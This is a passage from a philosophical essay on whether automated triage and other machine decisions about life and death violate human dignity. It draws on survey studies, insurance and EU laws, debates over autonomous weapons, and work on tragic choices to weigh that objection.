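In other respects the clerk treats Daniel better than the officer. The clerk can show him the table, the test results and the total, and anyone can check the addition. The officer can only tell him that, taking everything together, she thought Ruth was more likely to live. A public committee also debated and published the clerk's table, while nobody adopted the officer's way of weighing bad kidneys against a weak heart. Objectors should therefore prefer the clerk if they care most about reasons and public rules, and the officer if they care most about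 exceptions, but neither preference is yet an objection to machines as such.

### The clerk and the software

When software replaces the clerk, Daniel can get the same printout and contest the same test results. The criteria also seem to come from the same people, but *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) raises the concern that automating a decision usually requires outside experts, who then make policy choices that nobody has authorised them to make. This can happen even with a simple table. If a creatinine result is missing, the clerk will telephone the laboratory. A programmer has to decide beforehand whether the software should wait or assume that the kidneys are normal, and that choice could determine who gets the ventilator. The hospital can solve the problem by publishing such choices and having the committee approve them.

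People can also still be held answerable when software replaces the clerk. If either one adds wrongly, Daniel's family can sue the hospital. The clerk's manager can ask him why he made the mistake, and a hospital that uses software can name an official who must explain what happened. Only the committee can justify the table itself, and it is equally responsible in both hospitals.

However, a clerk can refuse to carry out a rule. If a misprint in the table sent every patient with asthma home, he would probably notice and stop, much as American juries used to acquit guilty people to save them from an automatic death sentence. Software would keep applying the misprint. This is a good reason to keep people in the procedure, especially if every hospital in a state uses the same program, although a clerk who is willing to break rules may also break them for a friend. But the clerk's ability to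 disobey protects patients only from a bad rule, so Daniel gains nothing from it when the table is correct and the clerk follows it.

The clerk also knows what death is, and the software presumably doesn't. Docherty thought that anyone who takes a life must understand its value. But suppose the hospital, to spare its clerk distress, gives him only case numbers and points and never tells him what the totals are for. He understands death as well as anyone, but he doesn't know that this sum will lead to one.

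If Daniel is treated no worse by this clerk than by an informed one, then the clerk's understanding of death contributes nothing. If he is treated worse, he lacks somebody who knows about him in particular. A hospital that uses software can provide that by requiring a doctor to read every refusal, tell the patient in person and stay with him. The doctor doesn't make the decision, but the informed clerk has no more influence over the result than she does.

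The objector can still insist that a human should consider a decision about someone's death, even if that human can't change it. This view isn't absurd, since a constitutional monarch signs laws she has no real power to reject, and many people would feel insulted if a machine stamped those laws instead. But the insult depends on what a society takes the signature to mean, as respect for enemies does in Sparrow's account. Researchers can at least ask people what a machine's refusal means to them.

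### What people report

The most relevant experiment is in Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), *Medical AI and human dignity*. They recruited 743 North Americans online, excluded those who failed attention checks, and kept 478. Each participant read two or three short stories about being a patient, from a set of twenty. In each story either a health professional or an AI app made the decision, and it was either favourable or unfavourable. Some stories were about a diagnosis, and others were about getting a kidney or a ventilator. The researchers collected 1,191 responses, 484 of them about kidneys and ventilators. The average ratings for those allocation stories were:

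| | Human gives it | AI gives it | Human refuses | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated with dignity and respect (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |
| Felt dehumanised (1 to 5) | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Decider was appropriate (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 4.28 | 4.61 | 3.66 |

The app made people feel more dehumanised by 0.5 to 0.7 points, or roughly 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. The experiment's best support for the objector is that even people who got the kidney or ventilator from the app felt more dehumanised than people whom a human had refused.

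The ratings for dignity and respect support the objection less. Among people with the same result, those who faced the app gave ratings 0.18 to 0.26 points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. Getting the treatment raised the ratings by about 0.5 points, whether the app or a human decided. In the diagnosis stories, the decider significantly affected these ratings, but the result did not. Formosa and colleagues suggest that patients see tests and questions as a sign that somebody takes them seriously, whereas an allocation feels impersonal whoever makes it. One participant whom a human had turned down wrote of being treated "as a number in an equation".

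The experiment doesn't compare the clerk with the software, because participants probably imagined a doctor exercising judgement, as the officer does, even though the professional and the app in the stories used the same data. To measure dehumanisation, the researchers asked whether the decider was treating the participant like an object. People may agree more readily when the decider is an app simply because they don't think an app can treat anyone as a person. The participants also weren't told how accurate either decider was, so some may have worried about mistakes.

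People can expect machines to be dehumanising and still accept them. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues surveyed 172 people in the UK for *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (2023). About 69 per cent found it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers, although 62 per cent agreed that AI would dehumanise health care and 73 per cent thought it less likely than humans to consider the details of a case. The more strongly people expected dehumanisation, the less acceptable they found AI. They rated accuracy as the most important quality in a decider and empathy as the least. But 87 per cent wanted a transplant committee to be able to overrule the AI, which suggests that they cared about exceptions. Respondents were not asked to choose between AI and a human, and the researchers think this may have made the answers more favourable to AI.

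In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (2024), Rolison, Gooding and colleagues measured how much better a program has to be before people accept it. In one study, 771 people in the UK rated how appropriate it was for human staff or a computer program to manage patient waiting lists. The staff scored 3.95 out of 5 and the program 2.93. Participants thought the staff were far better at communicating and feeling emotions, and the program was better at avoiding bias and errors.

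In a further study, 300 people judged imaginary referral centres rated from one to five stars on each of these qualities. Being human added 0.31 points on a five-point scale of appropriateness. An extra star for avoiding errors added 0.40 points, one for avoiding bias 0.31, one for intelligent decisions and good communication 0.22, and one for emotional experience 0.14. An extra star for avoiding errors was therefore enough to cancel the advantage of being human. A program with four stars for avoiding errors and three for everything else scored 3.00, while human staff with three stars throughout scored 2.90.

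This doesn't look like a belief that machine decisions are wrong even when they are accurate. But the centres in Rolison and colleagues' second study arranged non-emergency care such as physiotherapy, and people might accept a program for that and still refuse to let one decide who gets a ventilator.

Surveys can't settle whether a machine's decision wrongs anyone. Stone and Mittelstadt make a similar point about whether those who control automated systems are entitled to their power. The public can be mistaken, as it was about the energy company Enron before its fraud was exposed, and people become less critical of an institution once they depend on it every day. If dignity is a worth that nobody can lose, whether a patient minds the software or feels like a number doesn't settle whether they were wronged. People's reactions are direct evidence only on the version of the objection that relies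 on convention, and that evidence is mixed.

The reactions also matter because they affect behaviour. In the survey by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, 10.5 per cent said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI were used in liver allocation. If everyone who felt that way withdrew, a service with 1,000 willing donors would lose about 105, and patients could die as a result. A service might keep a human making the decisions for that reason, even if the software wronged nobody.

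### Accurate but unexplained

The learned model takes more about Daniel into account than the clerk does, because it uses his old kidney tests. If he had been more likely to survive than Ruth, the model might have detected it when the table didn't. But the fourth hospital can tell him only that his estimate was 58 per cent and Ruth's was 64. In the second hospital he would know that slightly lower creatinine would have put him level with her. In the fourth he can't tell which of several hundred facts made the difference, and perhaps no single fact did.

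Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, argue that this is unfair even if the model saves more lives. They hold that the procedure must be fair as well as the result. A fair procedure must be transparent, free of bias and accountable, and all three are hard to check when nobody can explain the result. Their main example is liver allocation, where researchers have tested neural networks, a type of learned model. Designers can leave out a patient's occupation, ethnicity and address, but the network may reconstruct them from combinations of medical facts. If that happened, a patient who was denied a liver because of where she lives would have no way to find out.

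The philosopher Alex John London thinks medicine should value accuracy above explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how the drugs worked, and London says that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. He thinks careful testing that shows the benefit is what matters.

London's examples are treatments, and a patient who takes lithium wants the same thing as her doctor. If the drug works, she needs no further justification. Daniel gets no benefit from the model's accuracy tonight. Telling him that the model works explains why the hospital uses it, but he also wants to know why Ruth came before him. Rueda and colleagues similarly worry less about an unexplained model that decides who gets a bed first when everyone will eventually get one than when somebody will go without.

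The officer's reasons may be opaque too. She may say that Ruth's heart was stronger when her real reason was that Ruth reminded her of her mother, and she may not realise it. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. We don't ask a judge to describe what happened in her brain, they said, so it should be enough for a machine to give the kind of reasons we accept from a judge. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations do call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

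A stated reason can help Daniel even if it isn't the real cause of the decision. Suppose the officer says she refused him because his lungs were worse than Ruth's. His doctor can point out that both patients scored 3 for their lungs, and the officer must then find a better reason or change her mind. Software can generate explanations for a learned model's decisions, but these may also misdescribe how the model reached its result. They would give Daniel the same protection only if the hospital agreed to reconsider whenever an explanation turned out to be false.

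Requiring explanations can also lead to more deaths if the explainable rule is less accurate. Rueda and colleagues accept that patients could complain if a hospital chose an explainable method that allocated ventilators badly. They cite a study in which citizens' juries mostly preferred accuracy to explanation for kidney transplants, but preferred explanation in criminal justice. This fits the difference between giving people medical treatment and blaming them, since a convicted man needs to know what the court holds against him.

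Sometimes a hospital doesn't have to choose between an accurate rule and one it can explain. If a short decision tree, like those Grand-Clément and colleagues computed for allocating ventilators, is nearly as accurate as the learned model, the hospital has little excuse for using a model it can't explain.

Public authorship is harder to preserve with a learned model. New York's committee debated whether age should count, and people who disagreed could say so. A committee can choose what a learned model predicts and which facts it leaves out, but the weights come from the data. COMPAS, for example, is a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that by supplying it to American courts, a private company gained influence over who stays in jail before trial, which had been a power of the state.

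Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues describe two ways of building an allocation program. Designers can train it on the past decisions of transplant committees, but it may then learn the committees' prejudices too. Or they can specify the aims and their weights, such as 70 per cent for urgency and 30 per cent for expected survival. Suppose one patient scores 80 for urgency and 50 for survival, and another scores 60 and 90. The first wins by 71 points to 69. If the weights were 60 and 40 per cent, the second would win by 72 to 68. Choosing the weights is a political decision, and if they are written down, the public can at least see them and object. In the survey, 41 per cent preferred the first method, 35 per cent preferred the second, and the rest had no preference.

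A design can also combine learned and written parts. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*, describe robots that examine casualties after a disaster with cameras, radar and other sensors. Learned models look for signs such as bleeding or closed eyes. A separate program combines these signs, using probabilities that the engineers set after interviewing three emergency medicine experts. Anyone can read and dispute these probabilities, such as the 70 per cent chance that a casualty with a head wound has closed eyes.

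In field trials with 20 casualties, played by volunteers and mannequins, adding the expert rules raised the share of correct assessments from 14 to 53 per cent. That is still far too low for a machine to work alone. The models that interpret the sensors also remain opaque, and the rules came from three experts rather than a public body. But the design shows that engineers can use learned models to establish the medical facts and let people write the rule that ranks the patients.

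### Laws that require a person

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests picked out by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the patients had already received the care. Because a doctor had signed the rejections, a law requiring only a human signature would not have prevented them.

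Several American states have since passed stricter laws. Since January 2025, California has forbidden health insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may do so, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. A 2025 Texas law bars reviewers of insurance requests from using an automated system to make any part of a decision to deny care. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally, using independent judgement and not relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

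California and Arizona therefore require someone like the officer. A clerk who had to follow a table would not satisfy either law, however well he understood the stakes. None of the three laws would help Daniel, because they govern what insurers pay for, and nobody denies that he needs a ventilator.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes emergency triage as a high-risk use. Once its rules for high-risk uses take effect, the people who oversee a triage system must be able to disregard or reverse its results, and patients may ask for an explanation of the part it played. But the Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act would apply to the learned model in the fourth hospital but not to the software in the third.

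The EU's older data protection law comes closer to the dignity objection. Since 2018 it has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means, including simple software. According to the regulators' guidelines, a human counts as taking part only if he has the authority to change the result. So Daniel would probably have a claim if the clerk had to follow a total a computer had calculated, but not if the clerk had added up the same points on paper.

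## What follows from the fact that societies already do this

Existing practices support different conclusions about the dignity objection. New York approved a protocol that ranks dying patients by score, while California and Arizona forbid insurers to refuse care as medically unnecessary unless a qualified person has considered the patient. A critic of the objection who cites New York has to explain why its protocol is better evidence than the insurance laws. Even if every society followed the same practice, that practice could be wrong.

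### From "we do this" to "this is permissible"

Sharkey notes that slavery goes back to the ancient civilisations of Mesopotamia, India, China and Greece, but that people came to see it as an affront to human dignity only from the nineteenth century. If a critic in 1750 had told an early abolitionist that his principles condemned something many societies had always done, the abolitionist should have agreed and kept his principles.

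So a practice can be evidence for premise 3, though it doesn't prove it. Guido Calabresi, an American judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, values law as a store of hard-won social wisdom, according to The New York Review of Books. A rule that has survived decades of complaints and amendments may reflect reasons that no single philosopher would think of.

This evidence is strongest when the people who bear the burden of a practice know about it, could object, and still accept it. Speed limits meet this standard fairly well, because most voters both use the roads and risk dying on them. Slavery doesn't meet it at all, because the people who accepted it were not the slaves. QALY weights that count against disabled patients also meet it poorly, since disabled people have contested them for decades. Most people in Britain have probably never heard of the transplant benefit score,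 so their silence is weak evidence that they accept it, and some of the patients who know it best want it changed.

### Removing the inconsistency

Three claims cannot all be true: (1) the dignity objection is sound, (2) if it is sound, it condemns triage by formula, and (3) triage by formula is permissible. The conflict between them doesn't show which one is false. The critic rejects the first, but an objector can instead reject the third and condemn triage by formula, or reject the second by finding a relevant difference between such triage and machine decisions.

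We should choose which claim to reject by how confident we are in each. At least one of them is false, so if we treat confidence as a probability, their chances of being false must add up to at least 100 per cent. If you are 95 per cent sure that triage by formula is permissible and 90 per cent sure that the objection would condemn it, the chances that these two claims are false add up to 15 per cent. The objection must then have at least an 85 per cent chance of being false, so you can be at most 15 per cent sure of it. By the same reasoning, someone who starts out 90 per cent sure of the objection, and 90 per cent sure that it would condemn triage by formula, can be at most 20 per cent sure that such triage is permissible.

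The sum also shows which examples help the critic. If you are 99 per cent sure that speed limits are permissible but only 40 per cent sure that the objection covers deaths that fall on nobody in particular, you can still be 61 per cent sure of the objection. The mandatory death sentence has the opposite weakness. The objection clearly covers it, but after *Woodson* few people will be confident that it is permissible. Triage is a stronger example against the objection than either, because it is both fairly similar to a machine decision and fairly widely accepted.

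It also matters whether a society could avoid the practice. Nobody could consider each road death individually before it happened, so accepting speed limits doesn't show that people would give up individual judgement where they could have it. When two patients need one ventilator, the hospital has to refuse one of them, but it doesn't have to use a formula to choose. New York's task force considered leaving the choice to doctors' judgement and decided against it. Its protocol is therefore stronger evidence than speed limits that some informed people think a rule can be preferable to judgement.

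### Three ways to be consistent

Someone who drops the objection can point to the clerk and the software that refuse Daniel for the same reasons. If the clerk does not wrong him, it is hard to see how the software does. They can also plausibly explain why machine decisions disturb people. Machines have often made mistakes that a person would have noticed, and a reaction that made sense then may persist even when the machine is more accurate.

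Someone who condemns these practices can appeal to history. Automatic death sentences were once ordinary law, and courts in several countries ended them because nobody had considered the individual prisoner. Triage by formula could be abolished next. The objector could also ask for someone with the power to make exceptions to review each refusal, without asking for scores to be abolished. That demand is reasonable, although it would take up doctors' time in an emergency. Software with a proper appeal process would satisfy it.

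The third response is that there is a real difference, and killing is the best candidate. Requiring human consideration only before a killing fits many people's convictions better than either of the other positions, though it still lets hospitals use software to allocate ventilators.

### Kahn's Restrictionism

A fourth position is that machine decisions offend dignity but other things can matter more. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn develops a version he calls Restrictionism. He thinks respect for dignity sometimes forbids, sometimes permits and sometimes requires autonomous weapons, depending largely on how well they work.

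He begins with a minimum standard for any action in a just war. The action must be militarily necessary, distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid targeting civilians, and minimize incidental harm to them. A weapon meets this standard if it does what a responsible soldier would do, even if it understands nothing about death.

He then imagines an officer, Gamma, who needs to capture a position in a just war. Gamma believes the only available soldiers would attack civilians, but also has autonomous weapons that can tell fighters from civilians very reliably. Kahn thinks Gamma may use the weapons. If capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of other civilians, he thinks Gamma must use them. He says the same even if a well-disciplined company is available, provided the weapons are even more reliable and nothing else counts against them.

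Kahn has not yet granted that the weapons themselves offend anyone's dignity, but he uses an example to show how they might. He describes a university that sends a robot into a derelict building to exterminate disease-carrying vermin, which few people would mind. But an army that sends a robot to kill people seems to treat them like vermin, and so to express contempt for them.

Kahn answers by ranking two levels of dignity. Torture, rape and enslavement violate basic dignity because they seriously damage a person's most fundamental abilities to live a self-directed life. Violations of non-basic dignity, such as some forms of bigotry, are wrong but do less of this damage. According to his Priority Hypothesis, someone who can prevent only one of the two must prevent the basic violation. Kahn thinks failing to protect civilians probably violates basic dignity, while contempt for enemy fighters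 violates only the non-basic kind. Gamma must therefore use the weapons in the first case too, even if using them insults the fighters they kill.

The ranking is plausible, but Kahn's sorting of the wrongs is open to challenge. He separates the fighters' deaths, which the law of war allows, from the contempt the weapon expresses. Heyns would reject this separation because he thinks a death nobody has considered is arbitrary and violates the right to life, which must be basic if anything is. Gamma would then face basic violations on both sides, and the Priority Hypothesis wouldn't determine which to prevent.

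It is also unclear what Restrictionism implies for hospitals. A patient who dies because a doctor misjudged her chances has suffered a terrible loss, but not obviously an attack on her dignity. For Kahn, failing to be as discriminating as possible in war is a violation because civilians die from it. If the same reasoning applied to medicine, every avoidable fatal mistake would violate dignity.

If dignity sometimes requires autonomous weapons, as Kahn holds, governments may have a duty to improve them, whereas nobody should develop them if dignity always forbids their use. Writing in July 2022, Kahn saw few if any settings in which such weapons would consistently do better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers.

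### Dignity with an exchange rate

An absolutist will say that anyone who weighs dignity against lives has already abandoned it. Kant defined dignity by contrast with price. If avoiding a certain number of machine decisions is worth one death, then dignity has a price, and we disagree only about how high it is. Germany's Basic Law calls human dignity "inviolable", and the judges who overturned the law allowing hijacked airliners to be shot down did not consider how many people on the ground it could save.

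Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) describe the idea behind this reply in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. Some commitments consist partly in refusing to make certain comparisons, so that, in their words, "To compare is to destroy." A woman who works out how much money she would accept to betray a friend is already a worse friend, even if she then turns the money down.

Kahn's ranking does not strictly contain an exchange rate, because he gives basic dignity something close to absolute priority. But non-basic dignity then gives way whenever the two conflict, which won't reassure the absolutist. The absolutist has a better argument, which is that dignity limits what we may do to people and is not something to maximise. For example, you can keep your own promise even if breaking it would make two other people keep theirs. Gamma could refuse to send the weapons on the same grounds, without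 comparing anything, but would have to keep refusing no matter how many civilians died.

Someone who weighs dignity against other goods can also deny that outweighing it means treating it as exchangeable for them. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, explains the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between conflicting beliefs and conflicting desires. A man who thinks he got married on a Friday, and then learns that it was a Saturday, gives up the first belief. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York, and chooses Aruba, he may still want to go to New York. Williams thought conflicting obligations are like conflicting desires, so a doctor who can save only one of two patients still has an obligation to the other.

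Once you have paid the baker his price, you owe him nothing more. But if a hospital overrode Daniel's claim to have a person consider his case, it would still owe him something, perhaps an explanation and a serious effort to buy more ventilators. An absolutist may think this is too little for a man who is about to die, but it shows that dignity can be outweighed without being for sale.

### Choices that societies hide

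Calabresi and the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt studied such conflicts in *Tragic Choices* (1978). They distinguished between deciding how much of a scarce good to provide and deciding who gets it. A government that pays for too few kidney machines has made the first decision, but the public may see only the second and blame the shortage on bad luck. They argued that societies hide these choices to preserve the values that the choices breach, such as the belief that life is beyond price.

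Societies can leave the second decision to a market, a political body, a lottery or custom. Calabresi and Bobbitt argue that each of these fails in its own way, so societies keep switching between them. Most of the examples in their book *Tragic Choices* (1978) come from medical technology, according to Kirkus Reviews. Seattle's treatment of kidney failure shows the pattern. In the early 1960s a committee of local citizens chose which patients would get dialysis, considering facts such as income and marital status. A magazine article made the committee notorious. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it, which ended the need to choose among patients and moved the problem to the budget.

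Calabresi later used a story, retold by Hackney (2014), to illustrate how people avoid seeing such choices. An evil deity offers a society a gift that will make life more enjoyable, in return for the horrible deaths of 1,000 people chosen at random each year. Most of us would be appalled by the offer, yet we have accepted cars, which kill more than thirty times as many people every year in the United States alone. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, Calabresi says that courts deciding accident cases also in effect price lives, but without the "heavy moral costs" of doing so openly.

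If Calabresi and Bobbitt are right, people accept some of these practices partly because they don't look at them closely. That weakens the evidence for premise 3. We can't infer whether people would accept or reject the practices if they saw them clearly.

### When the choice is exposed

Tetlock and colleagues tested how people react to seeing such a choice. They told 228 participants about Robert, a hospital manager who had to decide whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs, such as equipment and higher salaries. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off because it sets a life against money. In another version, which they call a tragic trade-off, Robert had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver.

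On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. When he saved Johnny, outrage was 1.51 if he didn't hesitate and 3.43 if he thought for a long time first. Long thought had the opposite effect when there were two boys and one liver. Outrage was then 3.18 if Robert thought for a long time and 4.37 if he decided quickly.

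These reactions support the absolutist's description of how people treat human life, but they don't show that Robert did anything wrong. The $1 million could have saved other patients, and NICE's committees have to consider such alternatives. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as tragic or routine. Many participants would probably have been less angry if Robert had said he was choosing between Johnny and three children who needed cheaper operations, even though the hospital would have spent the same amount.

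### A new wrong or an old one

Automation can expose a choice that people had avoided noticing. A transplant committee may balance urgency against expected survival for years without anybody saying how much each counts. If the hospital replaces the committee with a program that uses written weights, somebody has to enter numbers, such as 70 and 30 per cent. Patients may then be outraged at the program, although the committee had been making the same kind of trade-off. To tell an old wrong from a new one, we can ask whether the complaint would remain if a person applied the same weights. The complaint about double jeopardy for disabled patients would remain, so the program didn't create that problem.

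But automation can also hide a choice. Officials can say that the computer decided, and a learned model may have no written weights for anyone to dispute. Danaher thinks that handing over a tragic choice is sometimes good. People who make such choices for others can suffer for it, as the moderators who review violent material for social media companies do, and a machine can make the choices without suffering. He accepts that this may leave nobody responsible for the result.

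His argument suggests that machine decisions might introduce one new wrong. If Williams is right, a doctor who refuses Daniel should feel that she has failed him, even though she chose correctly. Software feels nothing, so Daniel may lose the regret that somebody owed him. But the regret doesn't have to come from whoever did the calculation. The hospital's director could approve the program, read the names of the patients it refused, and regret each death. A director who never read the names would be avoiding something she owed those patients, whether a program or a clerk had made the decisions.

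### Lives given up to avoid a way of choosing

The objector can also use the critic's method. Surgeons may not kill one healthy person and use his organs to save five, and hardly anyone wants to change this. Most countries also let people refuse to donate their organs after death, when donating could not physically harm them, and patients die on waiting lists as a result. Societies therefore sometimes let people die because they object to how those people would be saved.

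They also reject markets in organs. Econlib describes surveys by Tetlock in which 90 per cent of people opposed such markets. Part of Calabresi's reason is that a market would let unequal wealth decide who gets an organ, and that poor people would be eager to sell their own.

Courts also give up accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues point out that American trials often exclude evidence that would help establish the truth, because fair procedure matters more. Some legal theorists have even proposed excluding all statistical generalisations about groups, because they think each defendant deserves individual justice. A learned model consists almost entirely of such generalisations, so this proposal is closer to the dignity objection than the organ cases are.

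So a critic of the dignity objection can't settle the matter by saying that the machine saves more lives. But the objector still has to show that a machine decision belongs with the forbidden ways of choosing. The surgeon who takes one man's organs kills him, while a program that refuses Daniel a ventilator lets him die, as does a doctor who refuses him. The comparison with the surgeon is therefore more useful against weapons than against triage software.

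### Three more patients in a hundred

Suppose that 100 patients need 50 ventilators and everyone who doesn't get one will die. If doctors choose who gets them, 40 patients survive, compared with 43 if a program chooses. In a winter with 2,000 such patients, a health service that refuses the program will lose 60 more people. Nobody will be able to name them, because the program would also lose some patients whom the doctors would have saved. For every 100 patients, for example, it might save 8 who would have died if the doctors had chosen, and lose 5 who would have lived.

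Fifty patients in each hundred are refused whether or not the program is used. Rejecting it spares those fifty a refusal by a machine, but three more patients die, or one for about every 17 refusals. Anyone who thinks dignity can be outweighed has to say whether that is too many deaths. They could reject the program at this rate and accept it if it saved six more patients instead of three, but they need some idea of where the limit lies. An absolutist about dignity must refuse the program even if every patient it chose survived, which would save ten more in each hundred.

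The absolutist also has to consider what the patients want. Before anyone is chosen, the program raises a typical patient's chance of survival from 40 to 43 per cent. Some might give up those three percentage points to have a doctor decide. But if all hundred asked for the program, he would have to overrule them for the sake of their own dignity.

The average can hide a better reason to refuse. If the program raised the chance to 44 per cent for ninety patients and lowered it to 34 per cent for ten disabled ones, it would still save 43 of the hundred (39.6 + 3.4). The ten could object that the program was not in their interest even before the outcomes were known, and they could make the same objection to a printed table.

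A hospital might compromise by having a doctor review every refusal, with the power to reverse it. If the doctors' changes reduced the number of survivors from 43 to 42, the hospital would be giving up one life for every fifty patients whose refusal a person had considered.
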